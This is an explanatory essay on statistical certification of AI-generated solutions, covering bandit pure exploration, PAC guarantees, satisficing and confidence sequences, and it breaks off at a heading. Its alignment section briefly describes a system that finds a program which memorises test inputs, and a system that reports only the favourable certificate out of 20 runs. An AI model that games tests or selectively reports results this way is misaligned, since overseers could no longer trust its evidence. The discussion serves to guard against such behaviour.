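# Certifying that an AI system's solution is good enough with stated confidence

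## The setting: candidates, noisy tests and a rule for stopping

Pure exploration is the problem, in statistics and machine learning, of picking a good option using noisy trials. A procedure for it tries the options, stops, and recommends one with a guarantee, for example that the recommended option is, with probability at least 95 percent, within 0.05 of the best one available. Most of the theory comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, mathematical models of repeated choice among options of unknown quality. They are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), so papers in this field call trying an option "pulling an arm". *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces the model to work on medical trials in the 1930s, where a doctor has several treatments, does not know which works best, and learns from one patient after another. The doctor also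 wants to heal as many patients as possible along the way, whereas in pure exploration only the final choice and the number of trials needed to reach it matter.

The options can also be the outputs of an AI system. Suppose a system is asked for a program that converts dates from any common format into one standard format, and it proposes 20 different programs as candidates. A test draws one input at random from those that users will supply, runs one program on it and returns pass or fail. Each program's true value is its pass rate over all the inputs users will supply, which nobody observes directly. The tester sees only the proportion of tests passed, perhaps 90 out of 100, and that proportion could be different on another 100 inputs.

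If one program has a true pass rate of 0.90 and another has 0.85, and we test each 100 times, the worse program does at least as well as the better one about one time in six. With 20 programs, the top score reflects both merit and luck, and the scores alone do not show how much is due to each.

The pass-or-fail setting also covers tests that give scores between 0 and 1. Gong and Sellke (2023) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* that a tester can treat a score of r as a pass with probability r, which leaves every candidate's average unchanged.

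### The guarantee

Write p₁, …, pₙ for the true values of the n candidates and p* for the largest of them. The tolerance, ε, is how far below the target a candidate may fall and still count as good enough. The target here is p*, so if the best program has a true pass rate of 0.92 and ε is 0.05, every program at 0.87 or above qualifies. (Other standards exist, such as ranking in the top fraction of proposals or clearing a fixed bar.) The error probability, δ, is the largest allowed probability that the procedure certifies a wrong answer. With î standing for the candidate that the procedure recommends, the standard guarantee is

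$$\Pr\left(p_{\hat\imath} \ge p^* - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for all possible true values } p_1, \dots, p_n.$$

Whatever the true pass rates are, the procedure ends with a program within ε of the best at least 1 − δ of the time. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, call such a procedure (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", where δ quantifies "probably" and ε quantifies "approximately". When the procedure stops, it issues a certificate stating that this program is within 0.05 of the best, with error probability at most 0.05, under listed assumptions.

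The 95 percent confidence applies to the procedure rather than to any given program, whose pass rate is fixed and either lies within 0.05 of the best or does not. If someone ran the whole procedure many times, with fresh tests each time, no more than about one run in 20 would end in a wrong recommendation.

The guarantee needs two numbers, a tolerance for error and a confidence level, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a reason for each. The tolerance is there because exact correctness may take exhaustive testing, the only way to rule out very rare corner cases. Even an approximate answer can't be certain, since any random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so we also need a confidence level. Servedio is writing about learning a classification rule from examples, but both reasons apply here too. Telling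 apart two programs with pass rates of 0.9000 and 0.8999 takes a vast number of tests, and hardly anyone would care about the difference. There is also always some chance that a mediocre program will pass its first hundred tests.

The price of the guarantee is easiest to see on the simplest procedure that Even-Dar and colleagues analyse, which they call naive. Test every candidate the same number of times, ℓ, and recommend the one with the highest observed pass rate. For this to go wrong, some program more than ε below the best has to overtake it. That can happen only if the bad program's observed rate came out at least ε/2 too high or the best program's came out at least ε/2 too low; otherwise the best program would still be ahead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, limits the probability of each of these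 accidents to exp(−ε²ℓ/2). There are two accidents to allow for and at most n − 1 bad programs, so the total error probability is at most 2(n − 1)·exp(−ε²ℓ/2). It falls below δ once

$$\ell \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For 20 programs with ε and δ both at 0.05, that comes to 5,348 tests per program, or about 107,000 in all.

Increasing confidence (a smaller δ) takes far fewer extra tests than increasing precision (a smaller ε). Making δ ten times smaller, at 0.005, raises the number of tests by about a third, to 7,190 per program, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred. Cleverer procedures reduce the totals, but in the worst case they all follow the same pattern.

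### Which candidate next, when to stop, what to recommend

The naive procedure fixes the number of tests before testing begins. Better procedures adapt to the results, and *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) splits them into three rules. The sampling rule selects the next candidate to test and the stopping rule determines when to stop, both based on the results so far. The decision rule selects the candidate to recommend. Suppose that after 500 tests each, one program has passed 480 times and the other 19 have passed about 200 times. Continuing to 5,348 tests each would be wasteful. A good sampling rule would have dropped the 19 well before this point, and a good stopping rule would now end the testing. Even-Dar and colleagues' procedure drops losing candidates as it goes and needs far fewer tests than the naive one when the gaps between candidates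 are much wider than ε.

When stopping depends on the results, the number of tests varies from run to run, so researchers have to specify what they are counting. Garivier and Kaufmann define the sample complexity as the expected number of tests before the procedure stops. Even-Dar and colleagues use the same term for the number of tests on the worst possible run, which can give a different figure for the same problem.

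The tester also chooses what to hold fixed. In the fixed-confidence setting, the tester sets δ in advance and tests for as long as it takes. In the fixed-budget setting, the tester sets the number of tests in advance and tries to make the error probability as small as that number allows. Kaufmann and Garivier give the example of a company that wants to test two versions of its website for a limited phase and then show everyone the better one. If the phase can last until there is enough evidence, this is a fixed-confidence problem. If it has to end on Friday, it is a fixed-budget problem, and the company doesn't need to design a stopping rule. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, therefore lists only a sampling rule and a decision rule for the fixed-budget setting.

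In the running example, a total budget of 20,000 tests gives each program 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.05, the naive bound on the error probability is then more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 1,000 tests per program, the same bound supports 95 percent confidence only at a tolerance of about 0.12. A sharper analysis would improve these figures somewhat, but the budget would still limit the tolerance and confidence the tester can achieve.

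The two settings differ in their underlying difficulty. For fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann proved a lower bound on the expected number of tests for each set of true values, and gave a procedure that meets the bound in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. Qin listed the matching question for a fixed budget as open in 2022, and reported that for pass/fail tests the answer is not, in general, the same as under fixed confidence. For a system that never runs out of new candidates, Gong and Sellke found that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to log(1/δ) under fixed confidence, but must grow faster under a fixed budget, by an extra factor of (log log(1/δ))². Certificates fit most naturally with fixed confidence, because the tester commits to δ before seeing any results.

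### Where the theory came from

The ideas behind this setting come from several fields. In 1954 Bechhofer asked how many observations to take from each of several populations in order to rank their averages correctly with a chosen probability, given that the averages differ by a specified amount. In its simplest form, as Milton and Rizvi describe it, the experimenter takes one sample of fixed size from each population and selects the population with the largest value, which is essentially the naive procedure. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted in 1992) dropped the fixed sample size. The scientist begins with tentative experiments, uses the results to design more informative ones, and stops when the evidence is sufficient to announce a conclusion. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results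 from finitely many hypotheses to infinitely many. Chernoff's survey *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973) explicitly set out three decisions: whether to go on, which experiment to run next, and what to conclude at the end. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced a similar standard to computer science, requiring a learner to produce, with high probability, a program that is almost always right. Valiant used a single parameter h, with 1/h limiting both the chance of failure and the size of the error, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002), in *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to bandits and showed that a number of tests proportional to (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) is enough. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed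 Bandit Problem*, proved that in general no procedure can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their fuller 2006 paper, Even-Dar and colleagues asked when a learning agent has gathered enough information to declare with reasonable confidence that what it has found is approximately optimal.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, also want to know when a solution is good enough. A capable system told to find the highest-scoring program may find one that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Such programs may be rare among ordinary proposals, but a hard enough search for the maximum is likely to find them. A system that stopped at "good enough" might never find one. Researchers call the general aim of limiting the search in this way mild optimisation.

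The overseer is the person or organisation that decides whether to use the program. The program may be too long or too strange for anyone to follow, but a statistical certificate does not depend on following it. In principle, the overseer has to trust only the tests and some arithmetic.

Both hopes need checking. It is far from obvious that a stopping guarantee limits how hard a system optimises, because the inequality above puts a lower bound on the quality of the recommended program but doesn't limit the search that produced it. Whether an overseer can rely on a certificate, particularly when the system under oversight ran the tests, depends largely on the assumptions behind it.

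The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use, and Hoeffding's inequality requires that independence. A deterministic program yields only one piece of evidence per input, however often the tester repeats the run. Chernoff noted the same difficulty with medical diagnosis, where repeating a test is useless except to correct for experimental error. The inputs must also be new to the AI system, because a program that the system fitted to particular inputs will do better on those than on others. Finally, the tests must match the conditions of use. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Similarly, if the dates in the tests came from American users and the program is used in Europe, where 3/4 means the third of April, the 5,348 tests per program don't measure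 how well it will work there.

The certificate also assumes that the score measures the goal, because the mathematics uses only what the test records as a pass. If the test checks only that the output is formatted as a date, a program that turns every input into 1 January 2000 has a true pass rate of 1.

Finally, the certificate assumes honest reporting, which means disclosing every run as well as not inventing results. A system could run a valid procedure 20 times, with fresh tests each time, and hand over only the certificate for the program it prefers. Each run has an error probability of at most 5 percent, but the probability that at least one of the 20 certificates is wrong can be as high as 64 percent. The overseer sees only one certificate and cannot tell that the other 19 exist.

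## Three meanings of "good enough": near the best, in the top fraction, above a bar

The guarantee in the previous section compares each program with the best one on offer. A tester could instead ask for a program in the top 1 percent of everything the AI system would write, or for one with a pass rate of at least 0.70. The choice of standard determines what an overseer learns from the certificate and how many tests are needed, which ranges from 150 to about 3 million in the examples below.

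### Near the best of a fixed set

A solution is near the best if its true value is at least p* − ε, as defined earlier. Suppose the system now proposes ten date-conversion programs, and ε and δ are both 0.05. Under the naive method, each program needs (2/0.05²)·ln(20/0.05) tests, which is 4,794 per program and 47,940 for all ten.

Median Elimination, a procedure from Even-Dar and colleagues, tests every remaining candidate equally often, drops the half with the lowest scores, and repeats until one is left. It needs a total of order (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) tests, which removes the naive method's extra dependence on log n. For ten programs, the naive method's logarithm, ln(2n/δ), is about 6 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the saving is at most a factor of two, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel it.

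Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof that no procedure can do much better in general relies on the difficulty of telling two nearly equal coins apart. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.55, they average 50 and 55 heads in 100 tosses each, but chance typically shifts each count by about 5. When the probabilities differ by ε, the expected difference between the counts after m tosses of each coin is εm, while chance typically shifts each count by about √m/2. The difference is therefore clear only when m is well above 1/(4ε²), and reducing the probability of confusing the coins to δ multiplies the number of tosses needed by a factor proportional to log(1/δ).

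The proof applies this to any procedure that promises a coin within ε/2 of the best:

1. Give coin 0 a heads probability of 1/2 + ε/2 and every other coin exactly 1/2. The procedure must choose coin 0 with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Suppose that it tosses one of the others, say coin 7, fewer than a certain constant times (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) times on average.
3. Now swap coin 7 for one with a heads probability of 1/2 + ε. Coin 7 has become the only right answer, but with so few tosses its results look much as they did before. Mannor and Tsitsiklis take a set of typical records that all end in the choice of coin 0 and had a total probability above 1/4 before the swap. After the swap, each of those records is still more than 4δ times as likely as it was.
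4. The procedure therefore still chooses coin 0 with probability greater than δ, which breaks its promise.

The same reasoning applies to every coin other than coin 0, so each of them needs on the order of (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) tosses, and the total is of order (n/ε²)·log(1/δ).

The theorem describes how the number of tosses grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. For eleven coins, with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.004, the constant in the proof guarantees only that some case needs more than about 41 tosses, while the naive method would use about 76,000. The number required lies somewhere in between, but both figures change as predicted when the number of coins doubles or the tolerance halves.

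In a refinement in the same paper, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found that programs within ε of the best still need on the order of 1/ε² tests each (times log(1/δ)), even when most of the ten are that close and almost any choice would be correct. The tester has to rule out that one of them is much better than the rest. Clearly inferior programs need fewer tests, on the order of 1/gap² each, where the gap is the distance to the best.

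The tester needs far fewer tests if they know the list of true values but not which candidate has which value. The expected number of tests is then of order (1/ε²)·(n + log(1/δ)). The tester can pick a likely winner with modest confidence, check it against the known best value with high confidence, and start again if that candidate fails. This requires high confidence about only one candidate at a time instead of all n.

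### In the top fraction of an unlimited supply

An AI system that writes programs on request has no fixed list of candidates, because it can always write another. Its proposals come from a base distribution, the distribution of its outputs before any selection by score. Gong and Sellke model the candidates as an endless supply, with each one's true value drawn independently from an unknown distribution.

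"Near the best" can't be certified for such a supply without further assumptions. Suppose every program in one supply has a pass rate of 0.60, while in another, one program in a million has a pass rate of 0.95 and the rest have 0.60. Suppose also that a procedure draws 1,000 programs from the first supply, then stops and certifies one as within 0.05 of the best. On the second supply, the same procedure would draw only 0.60 programs 99.9 percent of the time and certify one of them in the same way, even though it is 0.35 below the best. Drawing more programs doesn't fix this, because the 0.95 program could be rarer still.

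Gong and Sellke therefore use a standard based on rank. Choose a top fraction η, and let α be the true value that marks off the top η of the supply. A procedure that recommends candidate î meets the (η, ε, δ) guarantee if

$$\Pr\left(p_{\hat\imath} \ge \alpha - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every possible supply.}$$

If η is 0.01 and the best 1 percent of the system's programs have pass rates of 0.90 or more, then any program with a pass rate of at least 0.85 qualifies.

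The obvious method is to draw enough programs to be confident of including one from the top 1 percent, and then run the naive method on those. With 368 draws, the chance of missing the top 1 percent is just under 0.025. That leaves 0.025 of error probability for the naive method, which needs 8,233 tests per program, or about 3 million in all. A smaller δ requires both more programs and more tests on each one, so the total grows with the square of log(1/δ). The best method before Gong and Sellke's had the same defect.

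Their procedure avoids this by splitting the work into two phases. The first phase estimates α, the top-η mark. It draws on the order of log(1/δ)/η programs and tests each one a moderate number of times that doesn't depend on δ. Some individual scores will be misleading, but with so many programs the estimate is still reliable. The second phase takes new programs one at a time, tests each thoroughly, and accepts the first whose average is no more than ε/3 below the estimated mark. It usually finds one within about 1/η programs, up to a constant factor. A smaller δ requires more programs in the first phase and more tests per program in the second, but neither phase needs both increases.

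The expected number of tests is at most of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)\,\log(1/\eta)}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A lower bound from 2018, which Gong and Sellke restate, is of order log(1/δ)/(ηε²), so the two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/η), which is about 4.6 for the top 1 percent. The lower bound has the same form as the one for a fixed set, with 1/η in place of n. This makes sense because it takes 1/η draws on average to find one candidate from the top η.

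*Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Pilliat, 2025) drops the tolerance and measures success by rank alone. The number of evaluations needed to find a top-ρ candidate among candidates of typical rank ν is then the product of two factors. One is the inverse square of the gap in true value between the two ranks, measured relative to the noise. The other is ν/ρ, the number of ordinary candidates for each good one. However large the gap, the tester needs at least about 1/ρ evaluations, because it takes about that many draws to see a top-ρ candidate at all.

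Pilliat's algorithm doesn't require the tester to choose η in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, its current recommendation is at every moment within a top fraction that shrinks as testing goes on. But this fraction depends on the unknown distribution of true values, so the user can't tell whether it is currently the top 1 percent or the top 20 percent. The guarantee therefore can't serve as a certificate on its own. The theorem also has a constant of about a billion, although Pilliat accepts loose factors to simplify the analysis, and a practical version of the algorithm does well in simulations.

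### Above a fixed bar

Often the overseer wants a solution that clears a specific bar. For example, a new program should have a higher pass rate than the one it replaces, which a firm may already know from years of use. Li and Cheung (2025) study this problem in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*. The tester is given a bar μ₀ and must name one candidate whose true value is at least μ₀, or answer "None" if there isn't one. The answer must be right with probability at least 1 − δ.

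Take a single program with a true pass rate of 0.80 and a bar of 0.70. By Hoeffding's inequality, a program below the bar has at most a 5 percent chance of an observed pass rate more than √(ln 20 / 2m) above the bar after m tests. That margin shrinks to 0.10, the program's real lead over the bar, at

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.10^2} \approx 150.$$

So 150 tests are enough if the program's score roughly matches its true success rate of 0.80. The score will fall below 0.80 about half the time, so a tester who wants a 95 percent chance of being able to issue the certificate needs about 350 tests. With a lead of only 0.05, equal to the tolerance used earlier, the formula that gave 150 tests would give 600, compared with 47,940 for finding a near-best program out of ten.

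These figures assume that the tester fixes the number of tests in advance, which would require knowing the lead. In practice the tester looks at the results as they arrive, and doing this safely requires slightly wider margins, known as confidence sequences. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (Chen and Li, 2015) discusses how many extra tests are needed when the lead is unknown. A tester who knows a candidate's distance Δ from the bar needs on the order of 1/Δ² tests at a fixed confidence level. Farrell showed in 1964 that a tester who doesn't know Δ can't avoid an extra factor of order ln ln(1/Δ) as Δ shrinks. That factor grows very slowly, from 0.8 at a distance of 0.1 to 1.9 at 0.001.

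With several candidates, the cost depends heavily on the answer. If at least one candidate passes, Li and Cheung show that the part of the cost that grows with confidence is of order log(1/δ)/Δ², where Δ is the best candidate's lead over the bar. It doesn't matter how many other candidates there are or how good they are. If none passes, the cost is of order

$$\log(1/\delta) \sum_{a=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2},$$

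where Δₐ is how far candidate a falls short. The difference comes from what the tester is claiming. "This program passes" is a statement about one program, and evidence about that program is enough to support it. "None passes" is a statement about all ten. If the tester skimped on one of them, its few results would look much the same if it were actually just above the bar, which is the coin-swapping argument again.

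By the earlier arithmetic, ten programs that all have a pass rate of 0.60 need 150 tests each, or 1,500 in all, before "None" is a safe answer. The number of tests a program needs rises steeply as its pass rate approaches the bar, from about 38 at 0.50 to about 15,000 at 0.69.

Li and Cheung's algorithm, Sequential-Exploration-Exploitation, first searches all the candidates at a loose confidence level for one that seems to pass. It then tests that candidate alone at the full confidence level, using fresh results because a search tends to pick candidates whose earlier results were lucky. If the candidate hasn't cleared the bar within a set number of tests, the algorithm goes back to searching at a stricter level. It accepts "None" only once the search is strict enough to justify that answer with error probability δ. The number of tests the search needs hardly depends on δ, so it becomes a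 negligible share of the total at extreme confidence levels, but at 95 percent confidence the search can easily take up most of the tests.

The 2025 paper left open how much the search should cost when several candidates pass. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, settled this up to logarithmic factors. Rank the candidates from best to worst. The tester can aim for the best one, which has the largest lead and so is the easiest to certify, or settle for anything at least as good as the j-th best, which is harder to certify but easier to find because j candidates qualify. The right measure of difficulty is the smallest total over all such choices:

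$$\min_{j}\left\{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta_j^2} + H(j)\right\}, \qquad H(j) = \frac{1}{j}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\max\{\Delta_{j,a}^2,\ \Delta_a^2\}}.$$

Here j runs over the passing candidates, Δⱼ and Δₐ are distances from the bar, and Δⱼ,ₐ is the distance between candidates j and a.

Suppose there are 100 programs and the bar is 0.70. One program is at 0.90, 49 are at 0.80, and 50 are at 0.60. With δ at 0.05 and constants left out, insisting on the 0.90 program comes to about 5,560: 75 to certify it and nearly 5,500 to find it. Settling for any program at 0.80 or above comes to about 420. Having many good candidates therefore makes this problem easier, whereas under the near-best standard each of them added to the cost. (The matching lower bound is proved only for values of δ below 10⁻⁸, but the 2026 paper's algorithm comes close to this cost at any δ.)

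A tester could reuse a near-best procedure here by treating the bar as one more candidate with a known true value and looking for the best of the eleven. Li and Cheung advise against this in both of their papers. The procedure would use most of its tests to find which of the passing programs is best, which the tester doesn't need to know.

### Three awkward cases

**Every candidate is bad.** Suppose the ten programs have pass rates between 0.05 and 0.12. A certificate that one of them is within 0.05 of the best is correct but useless, and the naive method still needs 47,940 tests to produce it. A top-fraction certificate has the same weakness, because the top 1 percent of a bad system's programs may all be useless. With a bar of 0.70, about a dozen tests per program are usually enough to justify the answer "None".

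The tester can easily repair the near-best certificate, though, by reporting the winner's observed pass rate with it. After 4,794 tests per program, Hoeffding's inequality also guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that all ten observed pass rates are within 0.025 of the true ones, so an overseer will see that the winner's rate is about 0.1.

**One excellent candidate is too rare to turn up.** Suppose one program in a million handles every date format correctly. Someone who draws 368 programs to find one in the top 1 percent has less than a 0.04 percent chance of seeing it. The certificate will be valid, but it won't show what was missed. Setting a bar that only the rare program can clear doesn't help, because finding one takes a million draws on average. If the supply is unlimited, the tester can also never justify answering "None", because the next program might pass. The evidence can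 support only the claim that passing programs make up less than some small fraction of the supply.

Missing the rare program is a loss if it scores so well because it is brilliant, but not if it recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Quantilizers choose at random from the top fraction to make picking a program that exploits the test unlikely, even though they will probably miss a brilliant one too.

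If no candidate in a fixed set reaches the bar, the tester can answer "None", but only after testing them all. This takes many tests when the best candidate is very close to the bar. At a distance of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.5 million tests, and at a distance of zero no number of tests is enough. Li and Cheung exclude that last case from their problem. A real tester can't exclude it, but can agree in advance to accept either answer when the best candidate is within some tolerance of the bar. This reintroduces ε and limits the number of tests needed.

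### Satisficing

The idea of stopping at a fixed bar comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) summarises his work. Simon wanted a theory of rational choice that fit the limited information and computing power of real organisms, and proposed that they look for an option that does well relative to a threshold. In 1956 he named this "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of an animal searching for food.

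Reverdy and colleagues split "satisficing" into two requirements, satisfaction and sufficiency. Satisfaction means that the chosen option's average result is above a threshold, and sufficiency means that the agent assigns this a probability above 1 − δ. An agent that requires certainty (δ = 0) never stops exploring, because no finite amount of evidence can provide it. With any δ above zero, the agent settles on acceptable options after a finite time. They assume that at least one option reaches the threshold, since otherwise the agent would never be satisfied.

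Their probability is the agent's degree of belief, given its prior assumptions and what it has seen, whereas the confidence in a certificate is a success rate over many runs. An agent with a badly wrong prior could be 95 percent sure and still be wrong nearly every time.

They also consider a stricter kind of bar, which they call robust satisficing. The agent sets a minimum for individual results and measures how often the option meets it. Suppose each test returns a score between 0 and 1, and a program scores 1 on 80% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average of 0.80 clears a bar of 0.70, even though it fails completely on one input in five. For pass-or-fail tests, a bar on the average and a bar on how often results meet the minimum are equivalent.

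*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows how much time an agent can save by satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. In the paper's simplest example, each of K options has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a single try reveals an option's value exactly. Finding the best option takes a number of tries proportional to K, but finding one above 1 − ε takes about 1/ε tries, however large K is. With ε at 0.05, that is about 20 tries, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm that picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, does badly here. As K grows without limit, it never repeats an option, because a better one always remains untried.

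In this example the agent gets within ε of the best of an endless supply, which Gong and Sellke showed to be impossible in general. It can do this because it knows the distribution of values, including that the maximum is 1 and that a fraction ε of the options lie within ε of it. "Near the best" therefore becomes a fixed bar at 1 − ε. Nobody knows the distribution of values for the programs an AI system might write.

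So far the tester has stopped, recommended a candidate and gone home. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, consider a system that goes on using its choices and wants to keep down its satisficing regret, the total amount by which those choices fall short of the bar. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

1. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picks one of that algorithm's choices at random. Since such algorithms come to favour good options, the pick gets better as the rounds grow longer.
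2. It tries that option a set number of times, so that a good option isn't thrown out for lack of data.
3. It keeps using the option for as long as a cautious estimate of its average (the observed average minus a margin for luck) stays at or above the bar. When the estimate drops below the bar, a new and longer round begins.

If some option's average is above the bar, the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The limit depends on how far the best option exceeds the bar, so options that fall just short of the bar don't raise it. If no option can reach the bar, SELECT does about as well as the ordinary algorithm inside it, measured against the best available option.

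Feng and colleagues point out that certifying one option and then using it permanently can't keep the total shortfall bounded, because the certificate may be wrong and nothing would ever correct it. If the certificate has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, and the option is 0.04 below the bar when it is, the expected shortfall is 0.002 per use, or 2,000 over a million uses. SELECT avoids this by checking the option for as long as it is in use, and it never issues a certificate.

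## Stopping on the evidence without losing the stated confidence

A stopping rule that depends on the results saves tests, but it also raises the risk of error, because the tester may stop just when a mediocre program looks good by chance. A sound stopping rule has to account for this added risk.

### What δ promises

δ describes the procedure, not any particular program, so reading a certificate with δ = 0.05 as "there is a 95 percent chance that this program is good" can be badly wrong.

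Suppose a tester checks 1,000 programs separately against a bar of 0.70, and only 10 clear it. The tester certifies those 10. Each of the other 990 has at most a 5 percent chance of being falsely certified, and if most of them are just below the bar, about 50 will be. So about 50 of the 60 certified programs are bad, even though the chance of a false certificate was within the 5 percent limit for every program. To work out the chance that a certified program is good, the tester also needs to know how common good programs are, and Bayesian methods start from an assumption about this.

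The problem is milder for near-best certificates. Every completed run produces one, so on average at most 5 percent of them are wrong. But certificates from runs that stop unusually early could be wrong more often.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

Suppose a tester is comparing two programs that are in fact equally good. After each batch of tests, the tester computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the difference and declares a winner as soon as the interval excludes zero. An ordinary interval has a 5 percent chance of excluding the true difference at one sample size chosen in advance. This tester checks after every batch, and a single miss is enough to declare a false winner, so the chance of error is above 5 percent.

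Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the resulting error rates in 1969. The table shows how often a tester would declare a winner between two equally good options. The figures for numerical measurements come from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). Those for pass-or-fail results come from Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003), which reproduces them from the 1969 paper.

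| Number of looks | Numerical measurements | Pass-or-fail results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | |
| 2 | 8% | |
| 5 | 14% | |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

Ten independent looks would give an error rate of 40 percent, but the real rate is lower because each look reuses all the earlier results. It is lower still for pass-or-fail results, because the first few looks can't produce a false positive when even five wins out of five aren't significant at the 5 percent level.

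The error rate never levels off, though. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average of t results keeps straying from its true value by about √(2 ln ln t) standard errors. This distance grows extremely slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed limit, including the 1.96 standard errors of an ordinary interval. A tester who can keep collecting results indefinitely will therefore always find a "winner". *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes such a researcher as "predestined to make a type-I error", meaning a false positive. It adds that the final data alone may not reveal the problem, so an overseer checking for it needs to know the rule the tester followed.

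Pocock's remedy is to plan the number of looks and apply a stricter standard at each one. For five looks, a result must be significant at the 1.58 percent level instead of 5 percent, and for ten looks at about 1 percent. Pocock reanalysed one lymphoma trial as if it had been planned with five looks. At the last look, the difference between two drug combinations was significant at the 5 percent level but not at 1.58 percent, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

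This works well for a clinical trial with a few scheduled meetings. It is less suitable for automated testing, where a result may arrive every second and nobody knows beforehand how many looks there will be. Even clinical trials often lacked this planning. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 included interim looks at the results. Of the 38 trials with a response to the question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

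### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value. The tester can therefore stop after any test without losing the stated confidence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this holds for any stopping rule, including one the tester makes up along the way.

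The construction is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose someone claims that a program's true pass rate is p, and a gambler with £1 bets that it is higher. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by exp(λ(x − p) − λ²/8), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bet. After t tests with S passes, the gambler has

$$M_t = \exp\left(\lambda(S - tp) - \frac{\lambda^2 t}{8}\right).$$

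If the claim is true, each test multiplies the money by at most 1 on average, by a result of Hoeffding's. Mathematicians call a process like this a nonnegative supermartingale: it never drops below zero, and its expected next value is never more than its current one. (If the two are always equal, as in a perfectly fair game, it is a martingale.)

Such a process, starting at 1, has a probability of at most δ of *ever* reaching 1/δ (Ville's inequality, 1939). Suppose δ is 0.05 and the gambler, who starts with £1, quits on reaching £20. If that happened more than one time in 20, the gambler would finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse.

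So if the gambler does reach £20, the claim is either false or the victim of a one-in-20 accident, and the tester can reject it. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, rearrange the condition to get a limit on the true pass rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every t,

$$p > \frac{S}{t} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t} - \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

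The drawback is that the last term doesn't shrink as the number of tests grows. If the tester picks the best λ for 1,000 tests, the margin after 1,000 tests is 0.039, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a sample size fixed in advance. But after 100,000 tests the margin is still 0.019, while Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.004.

The solution is to use many bet sizes, either by splitting the £1 between them or by switching from one to the next as the results accumulate. Howard and colleagues use the second approach to obtain an explicit formula. For results between 0 and 1, with p̂ as the proportion passed so far, it is

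$$\hat p \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{t}}.$$

With δ at 0.05, the margin after 1,000 tests is 0.065 if the tester can look at the results any number of times. That is about one and a half times the margin of 0.043 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one planned look.

Howard and colleagues have better methods and recommend this formula only to people who badly need a simple one. One of their numerical methods gives an interval that stays within twice the width of the ordinary large-sample interval while the number of tests grows by a factor of 100,000. The simple formula also makes the interval wider than necessary for very good programs, because it allows for as much random variation as a 50 percent pass rate would produce, and the results of a program that passes 90 percent of the time vary less. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars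 and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a formula that estimates the variation from the results and narrows the interval accordingly. It improves on an earlier formula of the same kind only after roughly 500 to 1,000 tests.

### Two ways to use the intervals

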